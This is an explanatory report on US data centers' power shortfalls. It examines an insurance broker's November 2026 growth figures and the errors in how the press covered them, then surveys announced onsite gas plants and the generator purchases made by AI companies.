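# AI companies' spending on gas turbines and small modular reactors, and Howden's November 2026 report

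## What Howden reported and how the press described it

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software. Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models takes huge numbers of chips that use a lot of power, and the largest AI campuses now planned in the United States would use as much electricity as a city. Most data centers buy their electricity from the public grid, but new ones often have to wait years for it, so a growing number of developers are planning their own power plants. Most of those plants would burn natural gas, while small nuclear reactors are a more distant prospect.

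In November 2026 several news outlets covered findings from Howden, an insurance broker. Their headlines featured the finding that data centers' power use in the US has grown about ten times faster than the grid. Some outlets also described AI companies paying for gas turbines and reactors to stay online. People in the industry disagree about whether that is wise. Some think owning a plant is the quickest way to get power, some think it mostly shifts risk onto the data center, and some think the effort should go into connecting to the grid instead.

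### How a data center gets its power

The grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity to customers. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is produced or used. One large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1 GW. Energy is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW data center running at full power for a year would use a little under 9 TWh. News reports confuse power and energy fairly often, but a share of the grid's capacity is not the same as a share of the electricity people use.

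Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so before connecting a new data center, the utility runs load studies, in which engineers model how the site would affect nearby lines and transformers when the system is under most strain. The utility then plans upgrades to the transmission lines, orders equipment, builds the lines and a substation, and gets regulators' approval. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, this process took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, because the projects are much bigger (some need several gigawatts) and grid operators are swamped with requests. Most manufacturers need two to four years to deliver a large transformer.

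New power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted more than 2,060 GW of proposed generation and storage waiting at the end of 2025, though many projects in such queues never go ahead. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune (2026) in September that utilities "notoriously move very slowly" because thousands of interconnected parts have to work together and any change takes careful study. He called the result a "mismatch in timing".

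S&P Global, a financial data company, describes three options for a developer in a hurry: wait for the grid connection, move to a less desirable site where the grid has room, or build a power plant behind the meter. Behind the meter means on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so the power reaches the computers without crossing the public grid. Data centers have had emergency generators there for decades. According to the engineering consultancy Cundall, operators now look to on-site plants to open a data center sooner, in some cases running part of it until the grid can supply enough power. On-site generation meant to run only until the grid connection is ready is called bridge power.

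A data center with a plant behind the meter can also be connected to the grid, and many operators want both. Self-supply means getting power from a plant built for the data center, whether the data center or a contractor owns it. Companies also sign power purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a plant's electricity on agreed terms, usually without paying until the plant delivers. If the plant is somewhere else, its power normally has to travel over the grid, so the contract alone doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection.

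A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns natural gas in it and uses the hot gas to spin blades that turn a generator. Turbines range from units that can be delivered by truck to power-station models that produce hundreds of megawatts each. A small modular reactor (SMR) is a nuclear reactor with an output of up to about 300 MW. Its designers want most of it to be built in factories, so that less of the work happens on site. S&P Global (2026), in a forecast of data centers' demand for grid power, lists SMRs among the sources that this demand is driving, along with revived nuclear stations, natural gas, fuel cells, solar and batteries. Gas turbines have been a standard commercial product for decades, while SMRs in the United States are still largely at the stage of design, licensing and construction planning.

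### Howden's business

An insurance broker works out what cover a client needs, negotiates with insurers, and earns a commission or fee when the client buys. It does not normally carry the insured risks itself. Data centers are a large market for brokers. Howden's *Data centre insurance*, a sales page, advertises policy limits of up to $5 billion and mentions a $1.6 billion insurance program for a single very large data center in the southern United States. According to a note on the page, staff may have gained some of the listed experience while working for other employers. Howden also says its brokers oversee 275 GW of generation and storage capacity worldwide.

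Howden has a financial interest in this subject because it arranges insurance for both power projects and data centers. Stuart Adam, who heads its US natural resources business, has led broker strategy for the utilities NextEra Energy and Dominion Energy. This work gives the firm little reason to prefer a private gas plant to a grid connection, or the reverse, but it does give the firm a reason to stress that such projects are complicated and that ordinary policies leave gaps in cover. In July 2025, Howden's *Construction Insurance for Data Centres* said that a power plant inside a data center project brings "a different set of risks" for insurers. Howden's *Is the surging data center demand reshaping how businesses look at environmental liability coverage?* lists finding "potential gaps" in cover among the firm's services.

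The growth figures may still be right, and anyone with the data can check them. Howden's commercial interest matters more for its judgments about how serious the new risks are and how much extra insurance they call for.

### One report or two?

The power findings seem to belong to a larger piece of work that first drew attention two months earlier. On September 15, Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, described a Howden report called *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*. ("Supercycle" is an investors' word for a boom that lasts many years. The property company JLL uses it too, for a build-out that it expects to need up to $3 trillion by 2030.)

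Howden's researchers overlaid a map of working US data centers on federal severe-weather records. Tornadoes and hailstorms had struck sites in 155 locations over ten years, but 20 of those locations accounted for around 80% of the affected floor space. By Howden's analysis, the data centers in those 20 places bring in about $16 billion a year. The report also dealt with war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also hit. Willard (2026) covered Howden's research on the same day as Rosanes, in *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*, written for investors in catastrophe risk. The headline credits Howden with the view that capital markets can take on some of the natural-disaster risk. "ILS" stands for insurance-linked securities, which pass insurers' losses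 on to investors.

Adam told Rosanes that developers often choose these storm-prone sites because they offer power and space. A shortage of grid power in the established markets can therefore lead a company to build a data center where tornadoes are common, even if it never considers building its own power plant.

The power figures reached the press on November 12, when Lisay (2026) reported them in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* for Insurance Business, the trade publication that had carried Rosanes's article. Insurance Business filed the piece under the keywords "Howden data center supercycle report". The keywords are decent evidence that the figures come from the September report or a follow-up to it, and they are the only link between the figures and that report in the coverage. Ten days later, in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, an article for Fortune, Arshad (2026)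 called the source an analysis by Howden and linked to Insurance Business, not to anything Howden had published. "Howden's November report" is therefore a convenient label for findings that the press picked up in November but that Howden may well have had in September.

### The findings

According to Arshad's account of Howden's analysis, the power going to US data centers has risen by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2% a year. The "ten times faster" figure comes from the ratio of these rates, which is 9.5. Data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. Howden calculated that to hold that share, they would need to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 GW, from off the grid by 2030, and thought this unlikely to happen. Lisay's article adds that power constraints are lengthening the time it takes to build a data center by as much as 72 months.

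A ratio of growth rates is easy to misread, because something small can grow much faster than something big for a long time before it catches up. If data centers use 5% of the grid's capacity and their demand grows by 19% in a year, they need extra power equal to just under 1% of that capacity. A grid that grows by 2% adds about twice that. By Howden's numbers, then, the grid in 2025 was still adding more capacity than data centers were adding demand. But other customers also want some of the new capacity, it may be in the wrong part of the country, and data center demand keeps compounding.

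The 19% may also overstate data centers' steady growth rate. Had both rates held steady for 25 years, data centers' power would have multiplied about 77 times and the grid's capacity about 1.6 times, which would put data centers at roughly 0.1% of the grid in 2000. That looks too low for a country that had already been through the dot-com boom. Howden may have averaged the yearly growth rates, and the average of varying rates is always higher than the steady rate that would produce the same total growth. The rates fit recent years better. Working back from 5% in 2025 gives about 1.7% in 2018, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory puts data centers' share of US electricity that year at 1.9%.

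Howden's 5% is close to an estimate from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) estimates that data centers use 4% to 5% of US electricity today and will use 9% to 17% by 2030. However, EPRI counts energy used, while Howden's figure is a share of capacity. Data centers run day and night, and many power stations stand idle for much of the year, so data centers with 5% of capacity should use rather more than 5% of the energy. Either Howden's figure is somewhat high or it includes power that data centers have secured but don't yet use.

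Lisay's figure of "up to" 72 months, or six years, is a worst case. It is quite believable, because JLL puts the average wait for a grid connection in the main data center markets at more than four years, close to Electrical Contractor's figure. However, JLL measures how long a developer waits for a connection, while Lisay's figure is the time added to construction. A developer who applies early and builds while waiting is delayed by less than the full wait.

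Analysts who don't sell insurance have also described the general trend that Howden reported. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published by Bloomberg's energy research arm, BloombergNEF, the day before Lisay's article, found that slow grid connections were holding up projects in the US and Europe and that developers had responded by planning gas-fired plants. Its main concern was emissions, particularly the risk that plants meant to be temporary would keep running after the grid connection arrived.

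### Three accounts of the same findings

On November 12, the same day as Lisay's article, the technology news site TechRadar published a story by Benedict Collins. Many readers read only the headline and summary, and these differ a good deal across the three accounts. For Fortune, the table also includes Arshad's reporting on the grid and on voters.

| Account | The tenfold gap | Companies and projects | Sums | Risks | What it credits to Howden |
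|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisay, Insurance Business, November 12 | Demand is outpacing the grid's growth | Unnamed "operators" | None | Delays of up to 72 months; gaps in insurance | The growth gap and the push toward on-site generation |
| TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, November 12 | Demand "outstrips supply" ten times over | Unnamed "AI companies" | "Millions", with no amount | An end to the AI boom by 2030; political obstacles | Nothing |
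| Arshad, Fortune, November 22 | 19% a year against 2% | "Big Tech" and its own gas plants | Trillions, for AI infrastructure in general | Late projects; angry voters; higher bills | The growth rates, the 5% share and the 2030 estimate |

Arshad's article is the most detailed of the three, and most of its material beyond the Howden figures comes from other sources. The headline's phrase "mismatch in timing" comes from Gramlich's September interview. Kathryn Burke of Marsh, another insurance firm, forecast that 50% to 60% of data center projects will run later than their developers expect. The article also cites $2.8 trillion of spending by Big Tech on AI infrastructure through 2029, from Citigroup, and $10.3 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032, from a Brookings study. Both amounts cover far more than power plants. The projection that data centers could use 12% of US electricity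 is from the Berkeley laboratory. Arshad says they could reach that share in 2028, while Fortune's September article said 2030.

Arshad also added that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3. He added, too, that two Cornell University researchers had calculated that data center growth led to $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs across four grids in 2025, of which data centers covered 38%. A hurried reader could easily attribute all this to Howden, the insurance broker.

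Collins made a plainer mistake. Howden compared two rates of growth, but TechRadar reported that demand from data centers is ten times the available supply. If data centers take about 5% of the grid's capacity, that claim is too high by a factor of about 200. None of the Howden findings above includes a prediction that AI will stop, either. The headline's warning of "a grinding halt by 2030" probably has an older source. In June 2026, TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* used the same words about a report from the research firm Gartner, which expected data centers' power needs to rise from 132 GW to 290 GW by 2030. Howden's estimate also runs to 2030, which may be why the phrase was reused in the new story.

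According to the TechRadar headline, AI companies are "funneling millions into gas turbine generators and modular nuclear reactors", but it gives no specific amount and names no company. Collins's key points repeat the turn to turbines and reactors without the "millions". The findings credited to Howden above are growth rates, shares of capacity and a delay, and none of them names a company or puts a dollar figure on turbines or reactors. Lisay's headline and summary and Howden's own data center page give no such total either. Lisay's summary does credit Howden with the observation that operators are moving toward on-site generation, so the activity in the headline has some basis in Howden's work. The "millions" should count as TechRadar's own word unless a Howden total turns up, and it is vague for a business where insuring one site can take a $1.6 billion program.

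## How much self-supplied power the report's figures imply

Howden's closest figure to a measure of self-supply is its estimate for 2030, which Arshad reported as up to 58% of data centers' power, or roughly 110 GW, coming from off the grid. The estimate is for a hypothetical scenario in which data centers keep growing at current rates while their share of the grid stays at 5%, and Howden thinks the result is unlikely.

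### The arithmetic

If 110 GW is 58% of the total, data centers would need about 190 GW in 2030 and would take the other 80 GW from the grid. If that 80 GW is 5% of the grid's capacity, the full capacity would be about 1,600 GW. With growth of 2% a year, the grid's capacity in 2025 would be about 1,440 GW, with data centers using 72 GW of it.

The percentage doesn't depend on the size of the grid. Suppose that data centers got all their power from the grid in 2025. Each year their demand grows by a factor of 1.19, while the grid, and so their 5% of it, grows by a factor of 1.02. After five years, the share they have to find elsewhere is

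1 − (1.02 / 1.19)⁵ ≈ 54%

This is close to 58%, but rounding can't explain the whole difference. Even if the true rates were just under 19.5% and just over 1.5%, the result would be only 56%. To reach 58%, demand would have to grow by about 21% a year for five years, or by 19% a year for a little over five and a half. Howden may have used a slightly higher rate or an earlier starting date, and the words "up to" suggest that 58% was the highest of several results. With 19% growth over exactly five years, the 110 GW figure would be about 93 GW.

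Nearly all of the 110 GW follows from the assumption that the share stays at 5%. Under that assumption, the grid's supply to data centers rises from 72 GW to 80 GW in five years, or about 1.5 GW a year nationwide, and other sources must meet 94% of their new demand. The grid has been adding much more than that. 451 Research, S&P Global's research unit, forecast that utilities' supply to data centers would rise by 11.3 GW in 2025 alone (S&P Global, 2025). BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gives 10 GW as the most new data center demand the US grid has ever connected in a year.

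No law or engineering constraint limits data centers to 5% of the grid's power. On a 1,600 GW grid, each additional percentage point would give them another 16 GW. At 10%, they would need to supply only about 30 GW themselves, and at 12%, none. EPRI's range for 2030, 9% to 17%, includes both figures, though it measures their share of energy rather than power.

### How big the grid is

The US Energy Information Administration counted about 1,190 GW of utility-scale generating capacity in the country at the end of 2023. Two years of growth at 2% a year would bring that to about 1,240 GW, which is about 200 GW less than the 1,440 GW that Howden's numbers imply.

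The 5% share is consistent with S&P Global's forecast for 2025 that utilities would supply data centers with 61.8 GW, which is almost exactly 5% of 1,240 GW. The 110 GW figure looks too high. Starting from 61.8 GW and a 1,240 GW grid, a 58% off-grid share comes to about 94 GW, and a 54% share to about 79 GW. The difference could have an innocent explanation. The agency's figure measures what plants can deliver in summer, which is less than the generators' total nameplate capacity. Howden may also have included rooftop solar, or its "about 5%" may have been nearer 5.5%.

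National capacity is a crude guide to how much power a data center can get. Much of the recently added capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night, while data centers run around the clock. Location also matters, because a new plant in Arizona does little for a campus in Virginia. More than half of the electricity executives surveyed by Capgemini (2026) called the clustering of large customers in one place a major obstacle to reliable service.

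### Ten times faster is not ten times as much

TechRadar's version of the tenfold gap is wrong even if "supply" means only the 62 GW that data centers already get. Ten times that is 620 GW, which is half the capacity of the entire US grid and more than three times what Howden's figures imply for 2030.

At Howden's growth rates, the share of the grid's capacity that data centers need would rise by a sixth each year, doubling about every four and a half years. Starting from 5% in 2025, they would need half the grid's capacity around 2040 and all of it in the mid-2040s. Demand would reach ten times the grid's capacity, the figure in TechRadar's version, in about 2059.

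Growth rates are unlikely to hold for that long. The engineering firm Arup cites a 1999 Forbes article that called it reasonable to project that the internet economy would use half the electric grid within a decade. By 2023, data centers were using about 4.4% of US electricity.

Requests for power far exceed what grids can connect, which may be why the TechRadar version sounded plausible. Michael Thomas, who runs the power-project tracking company Cleanview, reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that large customers seeking about 226 GW were waiting to connect to the Texas grid in November 2025, nearly four times the amount at the end of 2024. But a request costs much less than a data center, and many requested projects are never built. BloombergNEF found that one Ohio utility's queue shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW when the utility made applicants commit money.

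### Testing the 19%

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates of data center electricity use rule out growth of 19% a year since 2000, which would mean a 77-fold increase. In a 2016 study, the laboratory estimated that US data centers used about 70 TWh in 2014. Their consumption had risen by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% from 2005 to 2010, and by only 4% from 2010 to 2014, as servers and cooling became more efficient. These figures imply that they used a little under 30 TWh in 2000.

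The mismatch remains even after allowing for Howden counting power and the laboratory counting energy. Using 30 TWh in a year takes an average of more than 3 GW, so the data centers' connections must have had at least that much capacity. A 77-fold increase to Howden's 72 GW would have to start from less than 1 GW. If capacity started at 3 GW or more, its growth rate can't have been much above 13% a year. Howden may have counted only large, purpose-built data centers, which were rare in 2000, whereas the laboratory also included the server rooms and closets of ordinary offices.

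Data centers' share of US electricity rose by about 18% a year, from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, while the country's total use hardly changed. This recent rate is more relevant to a 2030 projection than the 25-year average, so mislabeling it does little to undermine the 58% figure. Growth could still slow, as it did in the early 2010s, when it fell to about 1% a year even as internet use kept rising.

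### Other forecasts for 2030

Howden's implied 190 GW is higher than the main independent forecasts. S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) puts US data center capacity at 62 GW in March 2026 and 152 GW by 2030. BloombergNEF expects 118 GW by 2030 and 194 GW by 2035. If the grid supplied 80 GW in 2030, as in Howden's calculation, self-supply would be 72 GW under S&P's forecast and 38 GW under BloombergNEF's.

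These forecasts are changing quickly. In July 2026, BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52% from its December 2025 figure. Another increase of that size would bring it close to Howden's total.

Forecasts of energy use vary just as widely. The consulting firm Bain expects that US data centers could use 409 TWh in 2030, an average of about 47 GW. S&P Global reported that 451 Research's low case is around 755 TWh, an average of 86 GW, for all of North America, including Canada and Mexico. Comparing these forecasts with Howden's 190 GW requires guessing how much of their power capacity data centers will use. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) assumes that large campuses will use 50% to 80%. At those rates, data centers with 190 GW of capacity would use between 830 and 1,330 TWh a year, at least twice Bain's figure.

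Utilities are also planning to supply far more power to data centers than Howden's calculation implies. Ben Levitt, a power analyst at S&P, said in June that utilities expected about 700 TWh of new data center demand over the next five years and were building it into their resource plans. That is an average of 80 GW, as much as Howden's calculation implies for all new and existing data centers on the grid. Utilities' expectations have been rising by about 30% a quarter since early 2024, so they may be too high, but few utilities seem to be planning for data centers to stay at 5%.

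### What developers have announced

Developers have announced plans for more than enough power plants to supply 110 GW. The largest count for the US is by Martos (2026) of Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects. In August she counted 189 GW of gas-fired plants meant mainly to power data centers, nearly double the total six months earlier. In November BloombergNEF counted 181 GW worldwide, 165 GW of it in the US, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

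| Count | What it covers | Planned | How far along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants built mainly for data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW under construction |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026, from EconoTimes | Gas plants proposed alongside data centers worldwide | 181 GW (165 GW in the US) | Mixed stages; not a forecast |
| S&P Global, June 2026 | Power supplies of any kind located with data centers | 180 GW at most | About 50 GW expected within five years |
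| Thomas, mid-2026 | 59 US data centers with plants behind the meter | About 90 GW | About 2 GW operating and 1 GW under construction |
| Uptime Institute, January 2026 | The seven largest AI campuses, five of them in the US | 45 GW | Proposals |

The counts overlap heavily, so adding them would count many projects twice. They also define self-supply differently. Martos includes plants dedicated to a data center as well as those behind the meter, which helps explain why her total is twice Thomas's. Definitions matter even more for plants under construction. Thomas counts about 1 GW when he uses satellite images to look for work on the power plant itself, and about 7.8 GW when he includes every site where any part of the data center is being built.

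Uptime also surveyed 377 proposed data centers of more than 100 MW around the world. About two-thirds of the projects proposed in 2025 would rely on the grid alone. Some of the very largest would generate their own power, so the grid's share of the planned gigawatts may well be lower. Uptime's total for 2025 matches BloombergNEF's 181 GW of gas plants only by coincidence. It is the demand of every giant data center proposed that year, whatever its source of power.

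### Why much of it won't get built

A developer can announce a power plant at little cost, and one that hopes to attract a tenant or investors has good reason to announce the full size of a campus, including phases it might build in the late 2030s or never. The developer of Homer City in Pennsylvania, one of Uptime's seven campuses, plans 4.5 GW of gas power and, according to Thomas, had not announced a main tenant as of mid-2026.

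Many of the plans lack basic details. More than half of the projects in Martos's count have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter have no stated start year. BloombergNEF was tracking 124 GW of onsite gas plants in July but could find a target date for only 56% of that capacity. Turbine manufacturers have multi-year backlogs, so a project without an order will struggle to be running by 2030. Jigar Shah, a veteran of the clean energy industry, also points to a shortage of workers to maintain turbines, according to Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem*.

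Many developers are also inexperienced. According to BloombergNEF, companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which account for 87 GW. Among those 100 projects, the typical one announced at the end of 2025 was 8.7 times as big as anything its developer had finished. Permitting problems can also stop a project that has money and a customer. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to fuel a 2.45 GW plant for OpenAI and Oracle, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 target.

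Past completion rates give a rough idea of how much to discount the plans. Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects* cites Thomas for the figure that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have reached commercial operation. At that rate, 57 GW of Martos's 189 GW would be completed. Uptime expects developers to build half of the giant data centers they propose, and half of those to reach their planned power. Only 25% of the planned power would then be used, which would reduce 189 GW to 47 GW. S&P's own estimate is about 50 GW within five years. BloombergNEF worked from demand instead and found that data centers would need 48 GW of onsite gas by 2035 if the grid never connected more than 10 GW of data centers a year.

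These numbers agree somewhat less closely than they appear to, since they measure different things over different periods. The computers will also receive less power than the generators could produce, because a plant without grid backup needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. S&P Global (2026) expects behind-the-meter resources to meet about 25% of new data center demand by 2030. It forecasts 90 GW of growth, so that would be about 22 GW, less than half of the 50 GW of plants it expects. Some of the difference may be spare capacity, and some may be plants that also serve the grid or open after 2030.

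More of the planned capacity may be built than historical completion rates suggest. Those rates come from a time when few customers would pay very high prices to get power a year sooner. Developers are also switching to engines and small turbines, which they can install much faster than large turbines. By Martos's count, the engine capacity planned for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. Since 92% of the capacity on Thomas's list dates from 2025 or later, most of these projects have had little time to either succeed or fail.

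Developers would probably fall short of 110 GW in 2030 even if construction went very well. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be operating at the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. Starting from 13 GW, developers would have to add more than 30 GW a year for three years to reach 110 GW. Gas plants under construction in the United States in mid-2026, for all customers, totaled 52 GW.

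## The case for onsite gas turbines and what companies have paid

Developers build their own gas plants mainly to get power sooner. A data center takes one to two years to build, while the grid infrastructure to supply it takes three to seven, according to *The sprint* (2026), a study by Rabobank's research arm. The wait is especially long in places where many developers want to build. The utility AEP Ohio told its regional grid operator in late 2025 that it couldn't reliably serve any of the 13 GW of new data center demand in its territory until the last quarter of 2031. A data center finished there in 2027 could wait four years for grid power.

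AI chips lose value whether or not they are running. Rabobank estimates that idle clusters of them cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year in depreciation and lost revenue. Electricity is 10% to 15% of a data center's lifetime cost, so if power from a private plant costs 50% more than grid power, the total rises by only 5% to 7.5%.

Developers also want a date they can rely on. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, describe how a utility may offer 500 MW for 2027 and later change the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive until then. By the time the date changes, the customer may have put up large deposits, and the utility often pays no penalty for being late. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, add that private suppliers' contracts tend to have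 stricter penalties. Both studies come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure. It predicted the rise of onsite gas early, so it has some stake in being right.

Reliability used to be a strong argument for the grid. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, puts the average availability of US grid power at 99.93%, or about six hours a year without power. A single private plant needs a lot of spare machinery to match that. But some AI companies now accept more downtime, which makes a private plant cheaper because it needs fewer spares. Many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for only 99% availability, or up to 88 hours offline a year, and have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

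Arshad reports that some states now require data centers to supply their own power, a model the industry calls "bring your own power".

### Types of generator

The machines that the press usually calls "gas turbines" differ a good deal, and many of the ones data centers are now ordering aren't turbines.

Small turbines on trailers are the quickest to install. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, makes a 16 MW model that an ordinary long-haul truck can carry, and crews can have it running within weeks. Aircraft-derived turbines, which are jet engines fitted with a generator, are somewhat larger. GE Vernova's two main models produce about 34 MW and 57 MW. They can go from cold to full power in five to ten minutes, so they make good backup once a grid connection arrives.

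The largest turbines produce about 400 MW each and usually go into combined-cycle plants, where the hot exhaust boils water and the steam drives another turbine. This generates 50% to 80% more electricity from the same gas. Utilities like these plants because fuel is a large cost over several decades. They are a poor fit for data centers that need power quickly, since construction and testing take about two years after the turbine is delivered. They are also hard to back up, because the failure of one turbine removes hundreds of megawatts.

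Gas engines have become the main substitute for turbines. They work like car engines but can be more than 45 feet long. They need fewer exotic alloys than turbines and waste less fuel when running below full power. Utilities rarely want them, so data centers face less competition for them. The drawback is that a 2 GW plant of 5 MW engines needs at least 400 of them, and if each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the staff will do more than 30 services a week.

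Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy gets nearly all the orders. Fuel cells are expensive but quick to install, and they emit few of the pollutants that delay air permits.

The figures in the table below come from Pandey and colleagues, except those for combined-cycle plants and the fuel cells' delivery time, which come from Rabobank. The efficiencies are approximate. Those for single turbines are derived from the combined-cycle figure, and those for engines and fuel cells from how much gas they use per kilowatt-hour.

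| Machine | Size of one unit | Share of the gas's energy turned into electricity | Wait after ordering | Installed cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small industrial turbine, including truck-mounted | 5–50 MW | 33–40% | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | 33–40% | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Large combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW to over 1 GW | About 60% | 3–7 years | $2,300–2,500 |
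| Gas engine | 3–20 MW | 38–43% | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 49–57% | About 3 months | $3,000–4,000 |

Small turbines and engines cost similar amounts per kilowatt. Pandey and colleagues found that the supplier that promised the earliest delivery date tended to win the order, almost regardless of the machine's other qualities. The wait times for turbines are from December 2025 and have since grown longer.

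A data center has to buy more capacity than it uses. For a site that needs 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues describe a plant with nine 30 MW turbines, or 270 MW in total. Seven run, another starts if one of them fails, and the last covers for maintenance. A site in a hot climate might need ten or eleven, because turbines produce less power in hot weather.

### Who has bought what

Announcing a plant is easy, as the counts of planned projects show. Cleanview, Thomas's company, listed 110 GW of onsite gas projects in October 2026, up from 20 GW in summer 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*. (The match with Howden's 110 GW for 2030 is a coincidence.) Sheldon Kimber, who runs Google's power developer Intersect, told Latitude Media that the pipeline was crowded "largely with trash".

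Equipment orders are better evidence, because buyers have to pay deposits. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter generators for AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. According to Rabobank, S&P Global expected in March that 22 to 32 GW of onsite generation would be in place by 2030. The orders are more than twice that, and they also exceed S&P's June estimate of about 50 GW within five years. Analysts may therefore be discounting announced projects too heavily. But an order does not guarantee a working plant, and some of the projects behind these orders have already failed, leaving their turbines for sale.

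xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set the pattern in Memphis in 2024. It rented truck-mounted turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure to avoid the wait for new ones, and added 34 truck-mounted engines from VoltaGrid, a company that sells power from its own generators. By Pandey and colleagues' account, xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips there in four months. The generators were bridge power, and the site has since taken the usual route of connecting to the grid and keeping them as backup.

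For its next data center, also in Memphis, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state let the first turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, a decision that opponents are challenging in court. In March 2026, it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. This time xAI is buying turbines as well as renting them. It merged with SpaceX in February, and SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing shows an April 30 agreement to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, according to the technology site Gizmodo. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing reveals Musk’s clean energy contradiction* puts the planned turbine purchases in the filing at $2.8 billion, which presumably includes that agreement. xAI has been running nearly 50 turbines in Mississippi, according to Electrek, a news site that covers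 Musk's companies. In November it installed eight more, converted from jet engines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

OpenAI and Oracle use onsite gas differently at two Texas campuses. In Abilene, the developer Crusoe has installed ten turbines with 360 MW of capacity as bridge power, and they can serve as backup later. In Shackelford County, VoltaGrid is supplying an off-grid campus with 2.3 GW from more than 500 gas engines. The computers will use up to 1.4 GW, and the rest is for cooling and spare capacity. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected this campus to open very soon.

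Meta's plants in New Albany, Ohio, show that buyers will accept a mix of equipment. Williams, a pipeline company, is responsible for two 200 MW plants there. One has 15 turbines of three different models and 15 engines, with a total capacity of 306 MW. Pandey and colleagues interpret the mix as a sign that Williams used whatever it could get in time.

Crusoe ordered 1.2 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, a company that is developing a supersonic passenger jet and has adapted its engine design to make electricity. The engine was still being tested in late 2025. Boom aims to make 200 MW of turbines in 2027 and 1 GW in 2028.

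The largest known purchase is Anthropic's. The company agreed in late September to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That comes to $2,000 per kilowatt, the top of the range for engines. OnePWR Solutions, a Texas power supplier, had ordered the generators about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Nobody has said publicly where the generators will go.

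| Site and user | Machines and supplier | Capacity | Sum | Owner of the plant | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis | Truck-mounted turbines from Solaris; engines from VoltaGrid | Over 500 MW of turbines near xAI's data centers by December 2025 | Rent, undisclosed | Solaris and VoltaGrid | Now mainly backup |
| xAI, Southaven | 41 permitted turbines, several makers | 1.2 GW | $2.8 billion of planned purchases, not all tied to this site | xAI, with some machines rented | Running and expanding |
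| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene | Ten turbines from GE Vernova and Caterpillar | 360 MW | $0.5–0.7 billion (estimate) | Crusoe | Installed |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Shackelford County | Over 500 Jenbacher engines from VoltaGrid | 2.3 GW | $3.9–4.6 billion (estimate) | VoltaGrid | About to open in September 2026 |
| Meta, New Albany | Turbines and engines from Caterpillar and Siemens Energy | 400 MW delivered, about 600 MW installed | $0.9–1.2 billion (estimate) | Williams | Rabobank listed them as supplying the campus in May 2026 |
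| Crusoe, sites not named | About 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic | 1.2 GW | About $1.2 billion, hardware only | Crusoe | Due 2027–28 |
| Anthropic, site not named | Caterpillar generators bought through OnePWR | 1.7 GW | $3.4 billion | Anthropic | Ordered |

The estimates multiply capacity by the cost per kilowatt in the previous table, and the one for Meta assumes its two plants are alike. The other figures vary in reliability. SpaceX's come from its own filing. The Anthropic figures come from one person who spoke to the Financial Times, and both companies declined to comment. SemiAnalysis inferred the Boom price from the announced order. None of these projects appears by name in the findings credited to Howden.

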